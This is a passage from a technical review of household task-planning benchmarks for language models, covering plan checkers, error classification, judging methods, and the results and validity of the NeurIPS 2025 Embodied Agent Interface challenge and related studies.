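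(GPT-4o's figures in the last column do not correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 35, so they may come from a smaller set.)

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may well do better when prompted directly. GPT-4o scored much higher on a benchmark that gave it more information. It completed 71.5% of the VirtualHome tasks in Embodied Agent Interface, where it received explicit goals and a selection of relevant facts, but only 8.0% of FullHome's VirtualHome goal tasks. The two sets contain different tasks, so not all of this gap comes from what the model was told.

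Some direct-prompting failures happen even when a model understands what the person wants. In a task that involved bringing bread to the couch, GPT-4o wrote placeholders such as "dining_area_id" where the simulator needed a number, and GPT-4.1 tried to pick up the bread without opening the freezer it was in. When another user was going to bed and wanted the home dark, both models tried to switch off a ceiling lamp that had no switch.

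### How TaskGround works

TaskGround divides the job between the language model and ordinary code:

1. **Select the objects.** The model reads the request and a short inventory of each room, then names the objects and rooms that might matter. A program looks these up in the full scene, discards any that don't exist, and adds nearby containers, surfaces and relations.
2. **Write the goal.** The model reads this smaller scene and lists conditions in the order the robot should achieve them, such as clean(table) followed by on(cup, table).
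3. **Add missing conditions.** Fixed rules insert steps that households usually expect, such as closing a dishwasher before it runs.
4. **Produce the actions.** A program turns each condition into actions, and adds any walking, opening or grasping that the preconditions require.

The two model calls together use about 4,700 tokens on a VirtualHome task, roughly one-eighteenth as many as the direct prompt. *Any House Any Task* describes a similar division of work, in which a trained language model writes subgoals in PDDL and a symbolic solver finds the actions.

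With TaskGround, the small Qwen model scores higher than GPT-5 does with direct prompting in three of the four columns. On VirtualHome goal tasks, the margin is four tasks out of 200. More importantly, Qwen never writes an action in this set-up and the code handles the preconditions, so the score reflects how well Qwen picks objects and states goals.

To find out where the gains come from, Li, Feng and colleagues removed parts of the method on the VirtualHome tasks. They also measured the percentage of hidden conditions that each version satisfied, counting both goals and process constraints:

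| Version | GPT-5, goal | GPT-5, process | Qwen3.5-9B, goal | Qwen3.5-9B, process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full scene, model writes the actions | 77.9 | 49.8 | 18.0 | 21.3 |
| smaller scene, model writes the actions | 81.8 | 49.3 | 43.8 | 15.8 |
| TaskGround | 91.2 | 67.2 | 79.3 | 52.5 |

A smaller scene helped Qwen a lot on goal tasks but hurt it on process tasks. According to Li, Feng and colleagues, seeing more of the relevant objects led Qwen to write longer plans, in which a missing precondition could stop execution early. Having the model write goals instead of actions greatly improved results for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen, and the household rules improved them further. Giving the method the truly relevant part of the scene raised success again, direct evidence that disclosing the relevant objects makes the task easier. Some tasks still failed even with this information.

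Li, Feng and colleagues conclude that inferring the goal and its constraints is a central bottleneck. Their ablations don't quite isolate this factor, because between the second and third rows of the table the model starts stating goals explicitly and a program also takes over writing the actions. The ablations lack a version in which the model receives the correct goal and still writes the actions itself. If the success rate stayed low in that version, planning would be the main difficulty.

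The household rules need the same caution. They include closing an appliance before turning it on and cleaning a dirty surface before putting something on it. The paper gives nearly the same examples of FullHome's process constraints, which come from common routines. Li, Feng and colleagues fixed the rules before the evaluation and did not use the hidden answers. But the rules closely match what the benchmark rewards, and the direct prompt doesn't contain them. Some of TaskGround's advantage on process tasks may therefore come from having these rules. Adding them to the direct prompt would show how much.

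## Checking a plan and classifying its errors

Once the schemas, the initial state and the goal are written down, a program can check any plan for the task. The procedure is short, but several of its details affect the score.

### The checking procedure

1. **Parse the output.** Extract an ordered list of actions from the model's text. If this fails, record a parsing error and stop.
2. **Check the names.** Confirm that each action is on the permitted list, that its objects exist in the scene, and that it has the right number of arguments.
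3. **Load the initial state** and take the first action.
4. **Test the preconditions** of the action in the current state.
5. **Update the state** if they hold. Remove the facts that the action makes false, add the ones it makes true, and save a copy of the result.
6. **Continue or stop.** After a legal action, return to step 4 with the next one. After an illegal action, record its position and the facts that failed, then stop.
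7. **Test the goal** in the last state. If the task has process constraints, test those on the whole saved sequence.

For a plan written in advance, it makes sense to stop checking at the first illegal action, because one error leads to others. A robot that never picks up the apple will also fail to place it, and counting both failures would overstate how flawed the plan is.

Parsing a model's answer can change the plan that gets checked. *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models on robot tasks, drawn largely from recordings of real robots. A language model first converts each answer into a list of actions. Its prompt permits only predefined actions, so it may turn an invented action into a legal one before scoring. A strict parser can make the opposite mistake and reject a sound plan for using "fridge" where the scene has "freezer". Evaluators can measure both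 problems if they keep the raw answers.

Evaluators who write their schemas in PDDL can use an existing program, VAL, for most of the procedure. Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox describe it in *VAL* (2004), and first developed it to independently check the plans that planners produced in the third International Planning Competition. VAL reads a domain file, a problem file and a plan, runs the plan from the initial state and reports whether it reaches the goal. When a precondition fails, VAL can report which one and suggest what would have to be true for the action to proceed. It also handles actions that take time and quantities that change continuously, such as the water level in a filling bath, but household benchmarks need little of this because they mostly treat actions as instantaneous. The evaluator still has to convert a model's answer into VAL's plan format.

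### Three plans under three sets of rules

In the apple chore, the robot has to move an apple from the table into a shut freezer and leave the door closed. Consider three plans:

- **Plan A** never opens the freezer: navigate_to(apple), grasp(apple), navigate_to(freezer), place_inside(apple, freezer).
- **Plan B** opens it while holding the apple: navigate_to(apple), grasp(apple), navigate_to(freezer), open(freezer), place_inside(apple, freezer), close(freezer).
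- **Plan C** opens it first and then fetches the apple: navigate_to(freezer), open(freezer), navigate_to(apple), grasp(apple), navigate_to(freezer), place_inside(apple, freezer), close(freezer).

The first rule set consists of Zhang and colleagues' actions with one repair: walking to an object puts distant objects out of reach unless the robot is carrying them. The second set also requires a container to be open before the robot puts anything in it. The third adds that the robot needs a free hand to open something.

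| Rule set | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFE-ETP actions, navigation repaired | passes | passes | passes |
| … and the container must be open | fails at step 4 | passes | passes |
| … and opening needs a free hand | fails at step 4 | fails at step 4 | passes |

Under the first set, plan A can put the apple in the freezer while the door is closed. Under the second set, plan A fails at that step. Under the third set, plan B also fails, because its fourth step is to open the freezer while holding the apple.

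Plan A is physically impossible, so the open-container condition is a clear improvement. The free-hand condition is harder to justify because the two-armed humanoid in Zhang and colleagues' prompt could carry out plan B.

All three sets depend on the navigation repair. In the original actions, the freezer stays within reach after the robot leaves it, so the checker rejects plan C's return to it at step 5. Plans A and B visit each object only once, so the repair doesn't affect them. Without the repair, the first set would accept two plans, the second would accept one, and the third would accept none. The third set would still accept a version of plan C without step 5, in which the robot puts the apple into the freezer while standing at the table.

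Placing an object still never frees the robot's hand, but this is harmless here because the robot only has to close the door afterward. If closing also required a free hand, the chore would be impossible.

### Types of error

Embodied Agent Interface, by Li and colleagues, sorts failures into types, which can distinguish two models with the same success rate. The first three types in the table are faults in the written answer, and the others appear when the plan runs.

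| Error type | Definition | Example in the apple chore |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | the answer is not in the required format | a paragraph of advice about freezing fruit |
| Hallucination (invented name) | the format is right, but the action or object does not exist | grasp(pear) when there is no pear |
| Wrong argument count | an action has too many or too few arguments | place_inside(apple) |
| Affordance | the object lacks a property that the action needs | open(table) |
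| Additional step | the action's intended effect is already true | opening the freezer twice |
| Missing step | a required fact is false and has never been true | placing the apple in a freezer that was never open |
| Wrong order | a required fact is false now but was true earlier | opening the freezer, closing it, then trying to place the apple |

To classify an action at run time, Li and colleagues' program asks up to four questions in a fixed order:

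1. Do the objects have the right properties? If not, the error is one of affordance.
2. Is the intended effect already true? If so, the action is an additional step.
3. Do the preconditions hold? If so, there is no error.
4. Did the failed precondition hold in any earlier state? If it never did, a step is missing. If it did, the order is wrong.

The second question has to come before the third. Opening a freezer that is already open violates the precondition that the freezer be closed. If the third question came first, this harmless repetition would be classified as wrong order at the fourth question, because the freezer was closed earlier in the plan.

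The three apple plans illustrate three of the error types. Plan A under the second rule set has a missing step, since the freezer has never been open. Plan B under the third has a wrong order, since the robot's hand was free at the start and is now full. Plan C under the unrepaired navigation rule is classified as having an additional step because the freezer already counts as within reach, but the walk is necessary and the fault is in the schema. An unusually high count of one error type for one action is a good reason to check that action's schema before attributing the errors to the model.

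The "missing step" category also includes some steps that are in the plan but come too late. Suppose the robot carries the apple to the freezer, tries to place it inside, and only then opens the door. Most people would call this a wrong order. The program checks only earlier states, and because the freezer was never open in any of them, it reports a missing step. It reports "wrong order" only when the failed condition was true earlier and then stopped being true. A model that includes every step but orders them badly can therefore appear to leave steps out. To separate the two cases, a checker could search the rest of the plan for an action that makes the failed condition true.

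When an action has several preconditions, the history rule also needs a convention for whether to test the failed precondition alone or all of them together. In plan B, the robot's hand was free earlier and the freezer is within reach now, but the two were never true at the same time. The error is therefore "wrong order" under the first test and "missing step" under the second. Li and colleagues' example, releasing a book that the robot must first have grasped, has a single precondition, so it doesn't show which test to use.

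### Execution success, task success and partial credit

Suppose a model is given the apple chore four times and returns plans A, B, C and D, where D is plan C without the final step of closing the freezer. Under the second rule set, B, C and D are executable, so the execution success rate is 3/4, or 75%. Only B and C reach the goal, so the task success rate is 2/4, or 50%.

Partial credit is the share of goal conditions that hold when the plan ends or stops. The apple chore's two conditions are that the apple is inside and the door is closed. Plan D satisfies only the first, so it scores 0.5. Plan A stops with the apple in the robot's hand and the door closed, so it also scores 0.5. The average over the four plans is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4, or 75%.

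| Rule set | Execution success | Task success | Average partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFE-ETP actions, navigation repaired | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| … and the container must be open | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| … and opening needs a free hand | 50% | 25% | 62.5% |

The model's answers are identical in all three rows.

With partial credit, an empty plan scores 0.5 on this chore because the freezer starts closed. Plan D, which does everything except shut the door, gets the same score. Counting only the conditions that were false at the start would remove the credit for doing nothing, but plan D would then score 1 despite leaving the freezer open. It seems better to keep all the conditions and report the empty plan's score for comparison.

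When a goal has several acceptable versions, Li and colleagues calculate partial credit for each and keep the highest score. Suppose the goal is to put two apples into two jars, one in each, and the robot puts apple 1 in jar 2 and stops. It has met one of the two conditions for the version with apple 1 in jar 2 and apple 2 in jar 1, and neither condition for the other version, so it scores 0.5. If the goal requires particular actions, such as touching a cat, the program also checks whether the plan includes them in the right order.

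The rates in Li and colleagues' results do not follow the simplest definitions. Their description treats additional steps as impossible to carry out, but these steps apparently do not make a plan count as non-executable. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on VirtualHome, 81.3% of plans are executable and the other six error types account for 18.6%. These figures total 99.9%, so the 1.3% of plans with additional steps must overlap with those groups. A checker that flags redundant actions and continues would accept plan C even without the navigation repair.

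Second, task success can exceed execution success. On VirtualHome, Cohere's Command R has a task success rate of 44.9% and an execution success rate of 44.3%. This can happen because the program tests the goal in whatever state the plan has reached when it stops, so a plan that achieves the goal and then attempts an illegal step can still count as a success. Whether it should count depends on the illegal step. Trying to pick up a second apple that doesn't exist is harmless, but other mistakes may not be.

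### Other ways of judging a plan

A symbolic checker is only one way to judge a plan. The main alternatives need different inputs and miss different things.

| Judge | Needs | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic checker | schemas, a full initial state, a formal goal | anything that the predicates leave out, such as a full freezer |
| Simulator | a modelled home and working robot skills | whether a failure comes from the plan or from the software around it |
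| Human grader | time and a clear scoring rule | small gaps that a person fills in without noticing |
| Language model comparing with a reference | a reference plan | valid alternatives, and single omissions that ruin a plan |
| Model that simulates the outcome | an image, a reference plan and its dependencies | errors in its own picture of what would happen |

**Simulators.** Some simulators add little to a symbolic check, because they test a list of preconditions and then jump to the result. A simulator that represents shapes and positions can also reject an action because an object doesn't fit or is out of the arm's reach, but more things can go wrong in it. *EmbodiedBrain* (ZTE NebulaBrain Team, 2025) introduces a test of 99 household tasks in the AI2-THOR simulator. People wrote a reference plan for each task and ran it in the simulator to confirm that it worked. A model's plan first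 passes through a parser that matches its words to actions and objects in the simulator. The reference plans seem to have bypassed this parser, so their success doesn't show how often the parser makes a good plan fail. Running the reference plans through the parser, reworded the way a model would usually write them, would give an estimate.

**Language models as judges.** The ZTE team's second planning test uses GPT-5-mini to compare a model's plan with a reference plan action by action. A program counts the matches and calculates what share of the model's actions match the reference and what share of the reference's actions appear in the model's plan. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two shares. Another version of the score counts only matches in the right order. Neither version tests whether the plan would work. The comparison also leaves out walking and searching, so it can't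 detect errors in them.

The two tests give very different pictures of the same models, all with 32 billion parameters:

| Model | F1 score against reference plans (%) | Success in the simulator (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 28.3 | 25.3 |
| RoboBrain 2.0 | 75.9 | 24.2 |
| EmbodiedBrain | 90.5 | 46.5 |

The two columns cover different tasks, so the gap between them is hard to interpret, but the change in ranking is more informative. RoboBrain scores 47.6 points higher than Qwen in the comparison with reference plans, but completes one fewer task in the simulator (24 against 25). RoboBrain may be better at writing plans in the expected style without being better at solving the tasks.

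EmbodiedBrain's score on the first test is also hard to interpret because a Qwen model wrote the reference plans, and what appears to be the same model judged EmbodiedBrain's plans during training. EmbodiedBrain may have learned that model's preferences along with better planning.

Human graders can recognise a valid plan that no reference contains and can object to absurdities that no schema rules out. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to mark short answers about objects and scenes, but had researchers mark the plans. A single mark of 1 or 0 doesn't show which step was wrong or which rule the grader applied. In the apple chore, one grader might pass plan A, assuming that anyone putting food in a freezer opens it first, and another might fail it. Having two people mark the same sample would show how often graders disagree in this way.

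**Models that simulate the outcome.** Luo and colleagues combine a reference plan with an imagined run. People annotate each reference plan with a graph of which steps must come before which, so that steps can change places when their order doesn't matter. A vision-language model then acts as the judge. From the first image it works out where things are, lists the changes that the task requires, such as an open drawer, and goes through the plan step by step to decide which of them would occur. It gives two scores out of 10:

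- Step score = ⌊10 × matching steps ÷ steps in the reference⌋
- Completion score = ⌊10 × required changes achieved ÷ required changes⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The final score is the sum divided by 20. With plan C as the reference, plan B matches six of seven steps and scores 8. If the judge decides that plan B achieves everything, it scores 10 for completion and 0.9 overall.

The scoring prompt contains worked examples that show how lenient the judge should be. In one, the plan leaves out picking up an apple, but the apple still counts as reaching the bowl. The plan gets 7 for its steps, 10 for completion and 0.85 overall. A symbolic checker whose placing action requires a lifted object would report a missing step. The leniency is right only if the robot's placing skill includes lifting. In another example, the plan pours sauce straight from the jar, while the reference uses a spoon.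 The sauce ends up in the bowl, but the plan scores only 0.5 because none of its steps match the reference.

Luo and colleagues found that this method's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human judgements, compared with 0.73 for a language model that rated plans without simulating them. They also had four judge models score the same 200 plans. Agreement was high for the step score, at 0.948 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but lower for completion, at 0.854. Two simpler prompts without the simulated run produced slightly more agreement on completion, at 0.859 and 0.900. These agreement figures are for the average of four judges. For a single judge, 0.854 corresponds to about 0.59, so an evaluator who relies on one model's account of what would happen can expect noticeable disagreement with another's.

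A high score also doesn't show that a model used the image. GPT-5.4 averaged 70.9 out of 100 on RoboBench's long-horizon planning tasks with images and 73.7 without them. Luo and colleagues call the human reference score of 54.5 an upper bound, but 14 of the 18 models exceeded it. They argue that the benchmark as a whole requires vision, and the text-only model did score close to chance on the perception questions. But for planning, the instruction and general knowledge of such tasks seem to be enough to match much of a reference plan.

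Having both a symbolic checker and a person judge the same plans can expose faults in either one's judgments. When the checker rejects a plan that the person accepts, the unmet condition it recorded usually makes it easy to tell whether a schema is too strict or the person assumed a step that the plan omits.

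## Results when the scene is described in text

A symbolic checker works from a list of facts about the home. In a text-only test, the model reads the same kind of list, so it can't misread an image. If its plan still puts an apple into a closed freezer, the error comes from its planning, its knowledge of the rules or how it wrote the answer. Tests with images can also include mistakes about what is in the room, so it helps to know first how often models fail when they are given the facts in text.

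### Four tests and eighteen models

Embodied Agent Interface, by Li and colleagues, splits a planner's work into four jobs and tests each. In each test, the model does one job and the benchmark supplies the output of the others.

| Test | The model receives | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | the initial state and an instruction | a formal goal |
| Subgoal decomposition | the initial state and the formal goal | a series of intermediate states; a search program fills in the actions |
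| Action sequencing | the initial state, the formal goal and the available actions | a plan |
| Transition modelling | the task and the actions' names and parameters | each action's preconditions and postconditions |

They ran 18 language models on 338 instructions in VirtualHome and 100 in BEHAVIOR. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are history, but the errors explain much of what later teams tried to fix. These are some of the results for action sequencing on BEHAVIOR, in percent:

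| Model | Executable plans | Successful plans | Missing step | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91 | 81 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 60 | 25 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 47 | 36 | 9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 42 | 34 | 38 | 15 |

Each point is one task. Of GPT-4o's 47 plans that could not run, 36 failed because a step was missing, though this count may include plans that had the step but placed it too late. o1-preview, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, made this mistake in only 6 plans.

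On VirtualHome, o1-preview lost its lead, succeeding on 65.2% of tasks compared with 78.4% for Mistral Large. It left out steps about as often as the other strong models did, but 6.6% of its answers did not parse and 11.5% named an action or object that doesn't exist, compared with 0% and 2.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its lower rank on VirtualHome therefore seems to come mostly from these formatting and naming errors.

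When a model writes subgoals instead of a full plan, a program finds the actions in between. On VirtualHome, GPT-4o's success rate was higher for subgoals (87.6%) than for plans (71.5%). On BEHAVIOR, success rates were lower for subgoals, falling from 81% to 60% for o1-preview and from 60% to 39% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model that writes subgoals still has to know which states can be reached from which, and in what order.

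### Format errors can hide planning errors

Structured Self-Consistency, by Xu and colleagues, is a method that mainly removes faults of format. It samples five answers, discards those that break the required format or use unknown actions, and picks the most common answer among the rest. Xu and colleagues tested it on VirtualHome with two models of 7 billion parameters. For the weaker one, OpenPangu-7B, the results for action sequencing were:

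| | Ordinary decoding (%) | With the method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that do not parse | 8.9 | 0.7 |
| Invented names | 12.5 | 5.9 |
| Missing steps | 51.8 | 58.5 |
| Executable plans | 17.7 | 34.1 |
| Successful plans | 14.4 | 32.6 |

Success more than doubled, but over half the plans still lacked a step. The increase in missing steps doesn't necessarily mean that the model planned worse. An answer that can't be parsed is never checked for preconditions, so fixing its format can reveal a step that was already missing.

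It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from voting. Xu and colleagues say in one place that the method leaves the prompts unchanged, but elsewhere they credit the improvement to "structured prompts and SSC". Their prompts include a rule that the character must be next to an object before using it, which could prevent some errors by itself.

### What ordinary speech leaves unsaid

For the task of serving a meal, every model in the 2024 tests wrote a goal with the chicken on the table, while the benchmark required it on a plate. Li and colleagues trace the error to the everyday phrase "put the chicken on the table", which people understand to mean on a plate. People asking for something leave out what everyone knows, so language models have read the phrase many times but have rarely seen the plate mentioned.

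Models also wrote goals that were too long. For a task about having a drink, GPT-4o listed an open freezer and water in a glass, which are stages on the way to drinking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 98.8% of the actions that VirtualHome's goals require, but only 14.0% of the actions it listed were required. The best overall F1 score for goals, which combines these two measures, was 42.7 on VirtualHome and 82.7 on BEHAVIOR. Part of the difference is probably because some VirtualHome tasks are as vague as "work", which makes it hard to guess what the annotator had in mind. FullHome's everyday requests require even more guessing.

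The parts left out of a plan are often preconditions. "Take the milk from the fridge" is a complete instruction for a person, or for a robot whose fetching skill includes opening doors, but it fails in a simulator where opening is a separate action. A missing step is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information that fridges have doors. It may have that information but write at the level of detail that people use.

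### Testing the model's own schemas

Transition modelling tests knowledge of the rules more directly, because the model has to write them. Li and colleagues compare the model's preconditions and postconditions with schemas that experts annotated, and calculate an F1 score from the conditions that match. They also give the model's schemas to a symbolic planner, along with the initial state and the goal. The model passes this second test if the planner finds a plan.

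The two scores can disagree in either direction. Suppose the annotated schema for place_inside(x, y) has three preconditions (the robot holds x, y is within reach, y is open) and two postconditions (x is inside y, the robot no longer holds x). One model forgets that y must be open and within reach. Another gets everything right but also requires y to be clean. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the five conditions as one set:

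| Schema | Share of written conditions that are right | Share of annotated conditions found | F1 | Can a planner store the apple? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two preconditions missing | 3/3 | 3/5 | 0.75 | yes |
| One precondition too many | 5/6 | 5/5 | 0.91 | no |

With the first schema and correct schemas for the other actions, the planner produces a plan in which the robot walks to the apple, grasps it and puts it in the freezer from across the room, through the shut door. The second schema describes the action better, but the planner finds no plan with it, because the initial state doesn't list the freezer as clean and no action in the chore cleans it.

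Something like this seems to have happened with real models. On VirtualHome, Llama 3 70B matched the annotations slightly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, with an F1 of 37.4 against 34.1. Yet the planner found plans in 12.2% of cases with Llama's rules and in 91.9% with Gemini's.

Li and colleagues found that models tend to leave object states, such as being open, out of preconditions and put too many into effects. Both mistakes make planning easier. Models tend to do the reverse with spatial relations, which makes planning harder. Li and colleagues warn that a plan the planner finds using a model's rules may not work in the actual environment.

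A planner's success thus shows only that the rules are permissive enough to reach the goal, and they may still be false. Checking the plan against the annotated schemas would catch the shut door. The F1 score compares the surface form of the conditions, so a model that writes "not closed" where the annotator wrote "open" would presumably lose credit for a correct answer.

### The NeurIPS 2025 challenge

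Embodied Agent Interface became a competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. In *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that 58 teams made more than 4,500 submissions. The teams developed their systems on public tasks with access to the official evaluator, and the organisers ranked them on a hidden test set.

The table compares the first two teams with Gemini-2.5-Pro, which the organisers ran zero-shot, meaning without training or examples for these tasks. All figures are percentages or F1 scores out of 100.

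| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | SingaX (second) | AxisTilted2 (first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR: goal interpretation, F1 | 85.4 | 86.2 | 99.6 |
| BEHAVIOR: action sequencing, success | 72.0 | 85.0 | 98.0 |
| BEHAVIOR: subgoal decomposition, success | 59.0 | 79.0 | 97.0 |
| BEHAVIOR: transition modelling, F1 | 58.1 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| VirtualHome: goal interpretation, F1 | 37.8 | 64.5 | 65.4 |
| VirtualHome: action sequencing, success | 67.6 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
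| VirtualHome: subgoal decomposition, success | 71.3 | 79.3 | 78.7 |
| VirtualHome: transition modelling, F1 | 45.1 | 99.5 | 100.0 |

The winners scored 98% for action sequencing on BEHAVIOR with a fine-tuned Qwen3 model that had only 0.6 billion parameters. Other general models have scored higher than Gemini's 72%. On the public tasks in 2024, o1-preview reached 81%. *LLM-Based Control for Simulated Physical Reasoning* (Demirhan and Zadrozny, 2026) describes an entry that used GPT-4.1 on BEHAVIOR with the official prompts, and asked again only when an answer was malformed or incomplete. It succeeded on 75% of the action-sequencing tasks.

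Gemini's two scores for transition modelling again differed widely. Its rules matched the VirtualHome annotations with an F1 score of only 45.1, but the planner found plans with them in 91.0% of cases. The winners' F1 score was more than double Gemini's, but their planner success was less than nine points higher. Demirhan and Zadrozny, using GPT-4.1-mini, got an F1 score of 40.6, close to Gemini's, but planner success of only 29.5%. An F1 score in the forties is evidently a poor guide to whether a planner can use the rules.

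### Training on the evaluator's corrections

Pradeep and Sreekala (2025), in *Evaluator-Guided LLM Distillation for Embodied Agent Decision-Making*, describe the winning entry. Together with the organisers' account, it gives this procedure:

1. A strong model, such as GPT-5-mini, answers a public task.
2. The official evaluator checks the answer and lists the errors, for example a missing precondition.
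3. A program adds this list to the prompt, and the model tries again, up to eight times.
4. The team collects the tasks and the verified answers, and trains smaller models to produce the right answer at the first attempt.

The small model never has to deal with an error message. It learns from answers that the evaluator has already corrected.

VirtualHome required a more complex system. The team trained a model with 32 billion parameters, and for subgoal decomposition they used Gemini 3.0 with the five most similar training tasks in the prompt. These examples raised the success rate from 74.5% to 77.6%. The official evaluator needs the correct answers, so the team could not use it on hidden tasks. They trained a second model to imitate its feedback, which raised the success rate to a final 78.7%.

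The second-placed team used the same error messages without training a model. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EAI Challenge in NeurIPS 2025*, gave whole error logs to GPT-5 and asked it to improve the instructions in the prompt. Bao and colleagues quote one of the resulting rules as "If CLOSED: OPEN before interacting". The team also put each question to models from three families and had another model choose the best answer. These methods did about as well as the winners' fine-tuning on VirtualHome, and almost all of the winners' lead came from BEHAVIOR.

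### Physical constraints or one simulator's conventions

Bao and colleagues blame the top models' errors on a "human-simulator mismatch", in which people leave out steps that the simulator needs spelled out, rather than on a lack of general knowledge. They think the 0.6-billion-parameter model did so well because it had learned the simulator's constraints.

Some of the rules the trained model learned are probably real physical constraints. Many of the errors the evaluator flags would be errors in any kitchen, because a closed container has to be opened before anything goes in and a full hand can't pick up a cup. On BEHAVIOR, 99% of the winners' plans were executable, compared with 80% of Gemini's, so the trained model broke far fewer rules of this kind. A company whose robots have a fixed set of skills might want this sort of training.

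Transition modelling looks much more like memorisation. The 2024 benchmark has only 63 action schemas, which recur across tasks. Unless the hidden tasks introduced new actions, a model can get a perfect F1 score by learning these definitions, including oddities such as a cooking action that requires a pan but no working stove. The third-placed team, CtrlAct, found that supervised training gave near-perfect results on this test with very little data, but helped only marginally with long plans. Niu and colleagues reached an F1 of 99.5 on VirtualHome without any training. A model probably can't reproduce the annotators' schemas that closely from knowledge of kitchens, so most of the information must have come from the prompt.

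Several other gains came from learning how the benchmark's designers phrase and interpret tasks. Pradeep and Sreekala say that their prompt examples convey "style + conventions". They gained 10 to 20 points on some measures by rewriting some BEHAVIOR prompts in a cleaner layout, without adding any information about physics. CtrlAct added a rule that an instruction to wash clothes need not have clean clothes as its goal, which fits the benchmark's annotations but would be strange guidance for a household robot.

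Niu and colleagues, the runners-up, concluded from their remaining errors on BEHAVIOR that some problems have a "specific ground truth" which no method could match "without overfitting to specific problems". They scored 85% on action sequencing, and the winners scored 98%. Niu and colleagues may have been too pessimistic, but if they were right, the winning model must have learned details of particular tasks.

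For transition modelling, I would attribute most of the improvement to conventions. For the plans themselves, the published scores can't separate the two explanations. A better test would keep the same homes and change a rule, for example by giving the robot one hand instead of two and saying so in the prompt. A model that understands preconditions would put down the apple it is holding before opening the freezer, while one that has memorised plans would try to open it with its hand full.

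### How new the hidden tasks were

This argument depends on how different the hidden tasks were from the public ones, which is unclear from the organisers' figures. Bao and colleagues list 4,745 hidden trajectories averaging 8.76 steps. That would make about 41,600 steps, but they give a total of 11,840.

The public set's 438 tasks are the entire 2024 benchmark (338 plus 100). The hidden set has 3,204 goals and 11,840 steps, each exactly four times the 2024 figure for VirtualHome alone. Four times the 338 original trajectories is 1,352, and 11,840 steps divided by 1,352 does give an average of 8.76. So the hidden set may consist of the 2024 VirtualHome tasks in four new versions, perhaps in different homes. Bao and colleagues mention six newly annotated scenarios but don't explain how they relate to these totals.

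The same figures leave no room for any BEHAVIOR tasks, and Bao and colleagues don't say how many there were. Every BEHAVIOR success rate they report is a whole percentage, which is consistent with a test of 100 tasks, the same number as in the public set. The test tasks may have been the public ones or close copies, though the matching numbers don't prove it. If they were, the winners had trained on the test, and their 98% success rate would be very weak evidence of how well their methods handle new chores. Until the organisers clarify this, the VirtualHome results are the safer guide to what the methods achieve.

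Bao and colleagues attribute VirtualHome's greater difficulty partly to longer tasks, but by their own figures its plans are shorter, averaging 8.76 steps against 14.6 for BEHAVIOR. Vague goals are a more likely cause. Even after training, the winners' F1 for VirtualHome goals was only 65.4, which may be close to the limit if different annotators would have written different goals.

The organisers planned a second challenge for a workshop at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026. EAI Challenge's *Competition Rules* (2026) provide for a hidden test set and forbid hard-coding answers and exploiting leaderboard feedback. The workshop's page (Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents, 2026) lists the challenge but no winners or scores. The official descriptions differ on whether the challenge covers only VirtualHome, as Li and colleagues state, or also BEHAVIOR, as stated in EAI Challenge's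 *Embodied Agent Interface Challenge @ CVPR 2026* (2026).

### Transfer to another simulator

If training teaches physical constraints, it should also help in a simulator that the model has never seen. Pradeep and Sreekala offer a little evidence on this. They trained on several tests at once and combined BEHAVIOR with VirtualHome, which helped with VirtualHome's goals but gave mixed results for subgoals and plans.

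*UniETP* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct test. It connects four simulators (AI2-THOR, VirtualHome, Habitat and BEHAVIOR) to one shared set of observations and actions, and has 536 test tasks and about 9,000 training tasks. The models work step by step and see camera images, so the test is not text-only. In the easiest mode, though, the model also gets a list of every room and object, marked boxes around the visible objects, and feedback after each action on whether it worked.

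General models do well when the scene is described in text. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 72% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 75%. In a harder mode, the list of objects omits movable ones, and the model cannot use shortcuts such as a single action for heating food. GPT-5.5 scored 27% in that mode and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33%.

To study transfer, Xu, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small vision-language model, on different parts of the training set. They divided the task types into a larger group and a smaller one with about a third of the types. These are the success rates on AI2-THOR, in percent:

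| Training data | Larger group of task types | Smaller group of task types |
|---|---|---|
| none | 23 | 31 |
| everything except AI2-THOR | 44 | 38 |
| everything except the smaller group | 55 | 49 |
| everything | 59 | 54 |

Training on the other three simulators clearly helped with AI2-THOR, so the model learned something that carries over. For the larger group, it got 21 of the 36 points that full training brings. For the smaller group, it got only 7 of 23, even though it had practised those types of task in other simulators. A model that knew AI2-THOR but had never practised those types gained 18. Familiarity with the simulator apparently mattered more than familiarity with the chore. (The 536 tasks cover four simulators, so a difference of a few points may be only a handful of tasks.)

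The transfer is also easier than between independent benchmarks, because all four simulators share UniETP's action names and answer format, and a model that learns the format in one can use it in the others. Some of the 21 points may come from learning the format rather than from a better grasp of what actions require. Repeating the experiment with different action names or a different answer format in AI2-THOR would show how many.

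Models that developers had specialised for robots did poorly. EmbodiedBrain-7B completed 15% of the tasks in the easiest mode and RoboBrain2.5-8B completed 21%, while Qwen3.5-4B, a general model, completed 41% before any fine-tuning. A larger version of EmbodiedBrain had easily beaten a general model of the same size on its developers' two planning tests. Xu, Zheng and colleagues suggest that such specialised training may not carry over to long tasks with many rounds of interaction. Some of the specialised models are also older than the general ones, so a fair comparison would test each specialised model against the model it started from.

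## Results when the model must plan from images

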